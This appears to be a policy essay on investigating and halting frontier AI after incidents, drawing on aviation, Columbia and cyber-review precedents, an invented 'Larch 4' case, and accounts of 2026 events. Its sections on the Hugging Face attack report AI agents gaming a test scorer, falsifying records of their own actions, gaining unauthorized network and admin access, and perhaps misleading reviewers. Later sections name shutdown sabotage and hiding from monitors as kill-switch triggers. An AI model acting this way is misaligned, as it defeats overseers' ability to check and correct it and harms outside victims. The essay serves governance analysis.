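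An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. A House committee later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in these roles said they perceived such pressure. The committee also found that some of these employees had known about safety problems and not told the FAA. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the FAA's certification system was generally effective and that delegation was a valuable part of it, but also recommended improvements.

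These findings are compatible because delegation had worked for many routine checks, while the crashes showed how badly it could fail with a new system that the regulator didn't understand. Frontier models are closer to the second case, since each one may have abilities that nobody has tested. The comparison is limited, though, because Boeing's representatives were its own employees, whereas an outside auditor of Larch 4 could at least work for other clients.

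Since Congress changed the rules in December 2020, the FAA has had to approve the individual employees who do its work, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The FAA also can't delegate certain work on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. A similar rule for Larch would require public officials to examine anything new about the model before private auditors took over the routine tests.

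The FAA also took back the narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In November 2019 it said that it alone would issue them for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after finding production problems. These decisions were a real penalty for Boeing, but they concerned the inspection of finished aircraft, while the MCAS failure had occurred in the approval of the design.

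From late September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates for both aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This let the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own before returning more authority. The agency could do so only because it still employed people who could inspect an aircraft. If California revoked the license of Larch's auditor in February, the state would need someone else who could test Larch 4 before March.

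## Outside reviews after an incident

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation, even though the FAA employs people who can inspect an aircraft. The NTSB began inside the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. Congress voted in 1974 to make the board fully independent because it might have to criticize the department.

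Investigation is often the first function to leave the ordinary channel. Suppose Larch 4 escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital in Brazil. Larch's chief executive may have approved the test, so if she led the investigation, she could be judging her own decision. She also gives up less by letting outsiders investigate than by giving a panel a veto over releases. The investigators may embarrass her, but they will leave after a few months, and she will still decide what Larch releases next.

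### Cause, blame, orders and damages

The investigators would ask how Larch 4 got out and why nobody noticed. That would still leave open whether anyone broke the law, whether Larch must change how it tests models, and how much it owes the hospital. One body could answer all of these questions, but an engineer who ignored an alert is less likely to admit it to someone who can punish her. The standards of proof differ too. A safety investigator can recommend fixing something that only might have contributed to the incident, while a court needs better evidence before it makes Larch pay.

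The NTSB finds the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't order an airline or the FAA to follow them. Under federal law, people suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected.

Outside reviews can never fully separate finding the cause of an incident from assigning blame. If a review finds that nobody had switched on the monitors, most readers will also take that as blame, even though a law can keep the review separate from any penalties.

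Damages are a poor substitute for an investigation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a plan by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly. Liability could make companies more careful, and lawsuits can bring out documents. But if Larch settled quickly with the hospital, other developers might never learn how the model escaped.

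### The Columbia board

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA already had a contingency plan, written after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The plan listed most members of an investigation board by job title. They were largely safety officials from the armed forces and other federal agencies. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board the same day and chose a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, to chair it.

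Listing the jobs in advance saved time and made it harder to accuse O'Keefe of picking friendly investigators. But the first version of the board's charter had it rely on NASA staff and report to O'Keefe, who ran the agency under investigation. Members of Congress objected, and some wanted a presidential commission instead. Within weeks NASA changed the charter so that the board could hire its own staff and release its report to Congress and the public without NASA's approval. Gehman also added five members, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride, and got NASA to take managers of Columbia's last flight off work that supported the investigation.

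The board still had ties to NASA, which paid for the investigation and put the added members on its payroll. This made them federal employees, so the board could avoid the Federal Advisory Committee Act and meet in private. The board also promised witnesses confidentiality, which encouraged them to talk but kept outsiders from checking some of its evidence.

The technical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Days after the accident, NASA's shuttle program manager publicly doubted that foam could be the main cause. To test this, the board had engineers fire a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

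The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organization as much weight in explaining the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers didn't obtain them. The board also criticized schedule pressure and a safety staff that depended on the program it was supposed to check. An internal team might well have identified the foam, but would have had more trouble writing the criticisms of NASA itself.

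In August 2003 the board published 29 recommendations and asked NASA to complete 15 of them before the next flight. It had no power to ground the shuttles. O'Keefe accepted the recommendations, NASA's own staff carried them out, and a second outside group checked their progress. In 2005 that group concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. NASA launched Discovery that July anyway. Another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle, and NASA waited a year before flying again.

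### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year. Its members, about 15 people from federal agencies and private companies, reviewed serious computer intrusions. The department asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

Even so, the board produced an unusually blunt report. In 2023 hackers linked to China stole a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They reached the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. In April 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had also published a theory about how the hackers got the key.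 It knew for months that the theory lacked evidence but corrected the statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

Microsoft cooperated, and its president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. A body without compulsory powers can achieve this when a company wants to keep its government customers, but a company with less to lose could have refused to answer.

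The board's private members knew cloud security from working in the industry, often for rivals or customers of the companies under review. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, a Microsoft competitor, and she stepped aside from the Exchange review. Stepping aside deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but each time a member does this, the board loses someone who knows the subject. Some critics wanted full-time members without industry jobs.

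On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. No law required the department to let the board finish.

The executive had also controlled what the board examined. Biden ordered the board to start with the Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software. Officials instead had it start with a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, and it never produced a full review of SolarWinds.

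A body that the executive may dissolve at will can therefore do good work, but it is least dependable when an investigation might embarrass the executive or continue past an election. The executive also created the Columbia board, but that board was much harder to dismiss because seven people had died and Congress was watching closely. A board investigating an AI incident that mostly damages computers may not have that protection.

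A statute gives a review body some protection, but not complete protection. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, before Brown's term ended. But Trump could not abolish the agency by memo, and its staff kept investigating crashes.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers when it disclosed the attack on 21 July. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done to computer systems and asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior.

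METR and Redwood jointly wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who did the work | OpenAI's staff, with outside advisers | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
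| Time | About five weeks from disclosure to publication | Six days at OpenAI over three visits, plus time for writing |
| Events covered | May to July, and OpenAI's planned changes | Officially 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely from 7 July |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers |
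| Who could withhold material | OpenAI | OpenAI, except for a general description of the review's scope and terms |

METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six of them, including how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions, resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the behavior. The reviewers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or how well OpenAI had responded.

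The reviewers took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public. It let them print 30 of the more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning in their private report. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers acknowledged that their wish not to discourage future invitations had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions. METR's Rif Saurous later described the same soft pressure to California's senators. The reviewers faced it even though they weren't charging a fee.

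### What the second and third visits added

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. It gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, but they suspected that a lot was still missing. On their second visit, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that had written them and succeeded for only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

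OpenAI then invited the reviewers back a third time and gave them a much larger set, whose agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. The reviewers first learned on this visit that some agents had successfully falsified the record of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts.

The outside reviewers measured what evidence was missing, and OpenAI supplied most of it, which is a strong argument for using outsiders. But OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, leaving the public with a report based on a minority of the evidence.

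The reviewers couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. The reviewers found mistakes in its work and said they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They couldn't question the internal research model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

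### Where the findings differed

Both reports describe agents that faced impossible test problems and looked for ways to cheat, but the reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that agents thought the site might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer but, as the reviewers understood it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

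The difference is partly one of emphasis. METR and Redwood's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, though the reviewers had little time to check those labels. The motive still matters for prevention, because a company can hide the answers better if agents only want answers, but if they want to deceive whoever marks the test, it also has to protect the records it would use to catch them.

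OpenAI's report was more useful on the warning signs. It described agents reaching the internet without permission by 26 May, two weeks after they began leaving notes for one another. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, which METR and Redwood did not investigate.

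Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that its account was less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July.

The most important gap in the outside reviews was how people at OpenAI responded to the incident, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. OpenAI let the evaluation continue in June. It recorded that its on-call staff had advised that stopping was not required, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. By contrast, the board that investigated the Columbia shuttle accident spent much of its report on the managers who didn't get pictures of the wing.

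### The inquiries in Washington

In September, two senators demanded answers. One of them, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a response by 24 September on whether OpenAI had restricted the METR and Redwood review, and when it had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. His letter also cites researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

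Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* that Hawley had opened his own investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behavior. Because Hawley sent a letter rather than a subpoena, OpenAI faced no legal penalty for a late or partial answer.

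Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents, and several senators agreed with him. But they did not agree on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

The Senate could go further in 2027 if a Democratic chair takes up the case. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, point out that Democrats will control subpoenas in both chambers from 3 January. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship. A group of House members has already asked for hearings and a full investigation in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar.

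The FTC, which is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Its investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders have little way to judge how far this one has gone. Because the commission's job is to decide whether a company broke the law, it could close or settle the case without explaining why the agents escaped.

### Australia's two inquiries

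Australia was investigating a different incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data entered three Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and obtained some files that weren't public. OpenAI didn't notice until August and told the government in September through a general public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

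The government commissioned a rapid review. The prime minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong, or whether the reviewers were lenient with Services Australia.

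Accepting a recommendation can also commit a government to less than it seems to. The government promised a new AI safety regulator, but under the recommendation on incident reports it only has to "consider" making those reports mandatory.

Parliament had set up its own committee in August, before the government knew about the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before it in October. He apologized and described new safeguards, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A week later the committee advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* gives the end of November as the date of the committee's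 final report.

A senator's request also produced almost 100 pages of official emails and texts, released on 23 November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The messages show delays and worry inside the government. The public therefore learned more about the government's conduct from the senator's request than from the review the government had commissioned.

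Nobody took up the question of criminal blame. Australia's federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Does a commissioned review get in the way?

There is some evidence that an ongoing investigation can delay answers to outside questions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put off journalists' questions two days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack because it was still investigating. OpenAI published its findings about five weeks after the disclosure. An executive who wants to avoid a legislator's questions could give the same answer for much longer.

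A commissioned review can also direct attention toward some questions and away from others. The press widely covered METR and Redwood's striking findings about agents that recruited and sacrificed one another. The findings include almost nothing about OpenAI's managers, because the reviewers had agreed not to ask about them. Two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that everyone known to have examined the attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

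The counterargument is that outsiders got the evidence much sooner this way. METR and Redwood were at OpenAI eight days after the disclosure, while Hawley's deadline for written answers came more than two months after it. The reviewers' work did not stop the public inquiries either. Blumenthal used it in his letter, and METR's president testified at the hearing. Senators without technical staff could hardly have found the falsified records themselves.

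On this evidence, the review helped the public inquiries more than it delayed them. That depended on OpenAI agreeing to publication and on the reviewers openly describing their limits. If Larch hired reviewers, kept their report secret and told legislators that experts had looked into everything, the result could easily be worse than no review.

Lawyers make that outcome more likely, because companies often have them commission the investigation in order to claim legal privilege and keep the findings out of court. Judges don't always accept the claim. In 2020, a federal judge ordered Capital One to give its security consultants' report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank, because it would have needed a similar report even without the lawsuits.

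### Terms that let both proceed

Larch could settle most of these problems in the contract with its reviewers, preferably before anything goes wrong.

Larch would first have to promise to preserve evidence, including messages, logs, staff emails and the model itself, even when nobody yet sees why it matters. When OpenAI took a compromised server offline in early July, it preserved the storage, although the leaders handling the response didn't yet know that agents had been using the server as a message board. A preserved model is of limited use if nobody can run it. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder. An outside custodian could hold a copy of the logs, so that a regulator who arrives six months later can see the same logs as the first reviewers.

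The reviewers should also be able to follow the evidence beyond the dates and questions they started with. Otherwise Larch could keep its own staff's worst mistake out of the review by choosing a later start date for the incident.

Larch can fairly withhold working attack methods, personal data and real trade secrets from the published version. It shouldn't be able to remove anything else, and the reviewers should mark every cut. Someone other than Larch should settle disputes about what counts as a secret. Public authorities could receive the full version, and the contract should let the reviewers speak to them without asking Larch first.

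The hardest term concerns immunity. Taking part in a review shouldn't protect Larch from a fine, a prosecution or the hospital's lawsuit unless a legislature has decided it should. Otherwise a company could buy protection by hiring its own investigators. But a company that expects every admission to cost it money will admit less. Australia's government expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report incidents promptly. That makes sense for penalties for failing to report, but much less for penalties for the harm itself.

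Individual witnesses have a better claim to protection than the company does. A rule could stop prosecutors from using an engineer's interview against her while leaving the logs and the company's decisions open to everyone. The Columbia board's promise of confidentiality worked similarly.

A contract can't make Larch agree to any of this. Writers at the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony and to bring in experts such as METR. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for something quicker, an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack supported by outside auditors. The administration could order that investigation without a new statute, but it could also end it, as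 it did the review of Salt Typhoon.

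## Emergency orders to halt a model

Even a quick outside review starts after the damage has occurred. If Larch 4 is still inside the hospital's network and Larch refuses to switch it off, someone may need the power to halt the model within hours, long before investigators could finish their work. People who would otherwise leave safety decisions with the company may accept this power, because a brief halt usually does much less harm than a catastrophe. They also have reason to fear it, since an official who can stop a model on weak evidence can pressure every company that sells one.

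### Limits on emergency power

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino take the dictatorship of the Roman Republic as the classic model of emergency power. When the Senate saw a grave danger, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator. He could suspend many ordinary legal protections, but he couldn't appoint himself, serve for more than six months or change the permanent laws. He was supposed to deal with the danger and then restore the previous system.

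Someone who gains power from an emergency will tend to see emergencies, so someone else should declare them. The other two limits contain the damage if the declaration was wrong. Modern constitutions often add a later review. In France, once the president has held special powers for 60 days, the Constitutional Council must examine whether the emergency still exists.

Ferejohn and Pasquino also found that established democracies now rarely use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Their legislatures prefer to pass ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary powers. A power to halt AI models would probably come from such a statute, so legislators would have to write the limits into it themselves.

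In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to renew over time. A president could act alone for about a week. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% could extend it for two more, 70% for another two, and 80% after that. Under these rules, a halt on Larch 4 would need 41 votes in California's 80-member Assembly for its first extension and 64 after about six months, when 17 members could end it by refusing to renew it.

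Even if Larch 4 is still dangerous in the seventh month, legislators will have had plenty of time to deal with it through an ordinary law, which needs only an ordinary majority. A bigger problem is that legislators can't easily debate secret test results and would find it odd to vote every two months on one company's product. A commission with access to the evidence could use the same rising majorities.

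### Emergencies that don't end

Governments are bad at giving up emergency powers. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. A president can renew an emergency each year with a brief notice, but Congress must pass a law to end one, and the president can veto that law. In 2019, Trump vetoed Congress's attempt to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Under Ackerman's rule, an emergency would instead lapse if legislators did nothing.

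A state of emergency can become routine. The statute behind American export controls expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under a declared emergency until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

A halt on an AI model could drag on because everyone will blame the official who lifts it if Larch 4 then attacks another hospital. If she keeps it in place for another month, few people will notice what they have lost. Even a halt that ends on time can do lasting damage, because a frontier model may have only a few months before rivals release something better. A six-month limit, which kept a Roman dictator's term short, could still be long enough to end Larch 4 as a product.

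### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already used export controls to halt two frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

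*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the order to a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Senior officials then asked Dario Amodei to withdraw the models, and he refused because he thought a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing them. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported this claim in an open letter.

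The department restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American organizations on 26 June and rescinded the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak, which is some evidence that the pressure worked, though not that it had to take the form of these controls.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts behind it unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his broader argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

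The order fails most of the classic tests. The executive branch declared the emergency, used the power and decided when to stop using it. The order had no end date, and officials at first told WIRED that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards. Security experts said this might be impossible. Congress has exempted export controls from most judicial review, so courts were unlikely to review the order later.

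The effects also outlasted the emergency. In return for the department lifting the controls, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Officials negotiated these duties, which may be sensible, in private with a company whose best products they had switched off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reserved the right to act again if Anthropic broke its commitments. Before the end of June, OpenAI had agreed to a White House request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations, which it had not planned to do.

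Customers who had done nothing wrong suffered much of the harm. Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued the government over the damage to its business. Ackerman proposes compensating innocent people whom the state detains in an emergency, and a statute on AI halts could do the same for customers when the state's evidence turns out to be wrong. That would also make officials slightly more careful.

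For future orders, the Atlantic Council's article proposes that the executive make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and that an order expire after 30 days without new evidence. The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, but requiring a written finding might have prevented the order. Requiring the harm to be ongoing seems too strict, because officials couldn't stop a model that was about to do its first serious damage.

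The article would also require CAISI, the government's testing center, to make the safety finding before the export control bureau could restrict a model. One office would then declare the emergency and another would act on it, but the separation is limited because both report to the commerce secretary. Companies may also tell CAISI less if what they disclose can be used against their models.

### California's proposed shutdown power

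In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. In September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch. CalMatters reported that he had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session. The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November.

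Under the proposal, as UA.News and Jefferson Public Radio describe it, an emergency at Larch would go as follows:

1. Larch 4 gets out of control, and Larch refuses to contain it.
2. State officials obtain compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
3. They order a halt, using the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. If cutting off one group of users is enough, they can't shut down the whole model.
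4. Larch must obey at once. It can challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
5. The officials rescind the order once the immediate danger has passed.
6. The Office of Emergency Services investigates, identifies lessons and updates the state's safety guidance.

This is a large improvement on the Commerce order. Larch would know what the state had to prove and could complain to a judge. But the same officials would declare the emergency and use the power, and one of the governor's own offices would run the inquiry. If the governor had pushed for a mistaken halt, that office might be slow to say so. An outside investigator, like the NTSB for air crashes, would be better.

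A statute would also have to define "compelling evidence", which isn't a standard of proof that American courts normally use. The second trigger is especially open to interpretation. California law already describes catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars, but officials could disagree widely about whether an agent that ignored one instruction showed a serious risk of losing control. The order would end when officials thought the danger was over, and that is the decision they have most reason to put off, so a fixed expiry date would be safer.

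The same recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI. A cap, whatever its merits, would be a lasting rule for the whole industry, so legislators should decide on it separately and not let officials impose it through emergency orders.

None of this is law. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", so a bill seems likely. California's plan to license auditors also matters, because officials would need someone who could produce the evidence.

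### Anthropic's proposal to ask a judge first

In a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, four months after the Commerce order, Anthropic proposed that officials should have to ask a court before blocking a model. This procedure would have protected the company from such an order.

Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal to California, under which independent evaluators inside a company would report dangers to the state's attorney general. If he concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, he could seek a court order suspending its use by customers, its use inside the company or its further development. The last two matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own tests, which a power limited to products on sale would not have covered.

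Anthropic is much less keen on switching off whole models. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that it opposes a requirement to build kill switches for entire models, and would rather disable a misbehaving agent or cut off a particular customer. In Infobae's softer account, Anthropic agrees that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but warns that a law concerned only with this could create false reassurance. In both accounts, Anthropic wants the smallest effective intervention, which California's "least restrictive measure" rule would also require.

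OpenAI supported shutdown controls and independent auditors in a similar letter, but did not propose letting a government block a dangerous model.

Anthropic's procedure does better than California's on the first classic test, because a judge has nothing to gain from declaring an emergency. It also clearly benefits Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and could not risk another surprise shutdown, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. Its weaknesses are time and expertise, since a judge who knows little about AI may have to decide overnight whether Larch 4 is out of control.

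### Seventy-two hours at Larch

In an invented incident, hospitals in California start losing access to their patient records, and the attack seems to come from accounts on Larch's AI model, Larch 4. Larch blocks 40 accounts but won't halt the model, because it suspects that thieves have stolen its customers' passwords and are using another company's AI.

| Hour | If a judge must approve a halt | If a judge reviews a halt afterwards |
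|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack begins | The attack begins |
| 6 | Larch refuses to halt the model | Larch refuses to halt the model |
| 10 | Officials start preparing a court application | Officials order a halt |
| 12 | Larch 4 is still running | Larch stops the model |
| 30 | The judge hears both sides | Larch is preparing its challenge |
| 36 | The judge rules, and Larch stops the model if she grants the order | Larch 4 is still off |
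| 60 | | The judge hears both sides |
| 72 | | The judge upholds the halt, or lifts it and Larch restores service |

Suppose Larch 4 is responsible and reaches another hospital every two hours. If officials can halt it before a judge approves, it reaches 6 hospitals, compared with 18 if they need approval first. In the extra 24 hours, 12 more hospitals lose their records.

If Larch is right about the thieves, officials who act without prior approval switch off the wrong model for 60 hours. The attack continues, and clinics cannot use Larch 4 to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If the officials had needed approval, the judge could have heard Larch's evidence and refused.

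The choice depends on how likely it is that Larch 4 is to blame. Count each hospital that loses its records as 1 unit of harm and the wrongful 60-hour outage as 4. Assume also that the judge gets the answer right. If *p* is the probability that Larch 4 is responsible, acting first is better when

12*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is more than 25%.

"Compelling evidence" surely means a probability well above 25%. A rule like California's would therefore make officials wait in some cases where an immediate halt had better odds. That can still be the right rule, because officials under pressure may overestimate *p*, and a few may invent a danger to punish a company they dislike. But the faster the attack, the more harm waiting can do.

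Whether officials should act depends more on the size of the intervention than on the quality of the argument about evidence. If cutting Larch 4's connections to hospital networks would stop the attack just as well, a mistake might do only half a unit of harm, and officials should act whenever the probability of an attack is above 4%. This is a good reason to let them impose minor restrictions on weaker evidence than they need for a full shutdown.

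Legislators could also combine the two procedures. Officials could halt Larch 4 at once, but the halt would lapse after 24 hours unless a judge confirmed it. A mistaken outage would then last from hour 12 to hour 36, and the break-even probability would fall to about 12% if the harm grows steadily. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve surveillance of a suspected foreign spy in an emergency, but requires an application to a special court within seven days.

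All of this assumes that someone outside Larch knows about the attack by hour 6. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That change may do as much good as the shutdown power, though even 48 hours would be too slow in this example.

### The bills in Congress

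Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the bill. The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to limit, suspend or shut down a model. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

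Larch could first ask the secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Larch could later go to a federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill would let officials act if unintended AI conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a much lower threshold than Anthropic wants. According to Infobae, Anthropic gave federal legislators a draft that would allow a model to be blocked only if it risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. This part of the bill also requires the harm to have already happened, whereas Anthropic's draft requires only a risk.

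Other triggers in the bill require no damage. They include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or getting unauthorized access to its own weights. These are useful because investigators can check whether they happened. Another trigger, pursuing a goal that the developer never intended, is much vaguer and could cover minor misbehavior.

The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Its emergency provisions mostly concern behavior outside controlled testing, and it covers only systems that outsiders can use and that earn at least $500 million a year. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model with no customers. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because it covers internal use.

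Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were more likely to misuse the power, and that companies might do the minimum the law required and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is more convincing for an attack that lasts an afternoon than for one that lasts a weekend, as July's did. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss after the June order, although that order also shows that officials don't need this bill to misuse their power. A statute with defined triggers and an appeal could leave companies better protected than they are now.

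Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. None of the other plans would work without a switch, but Kennedy's bill alone wouldn't help if Larch refused to use its switch.

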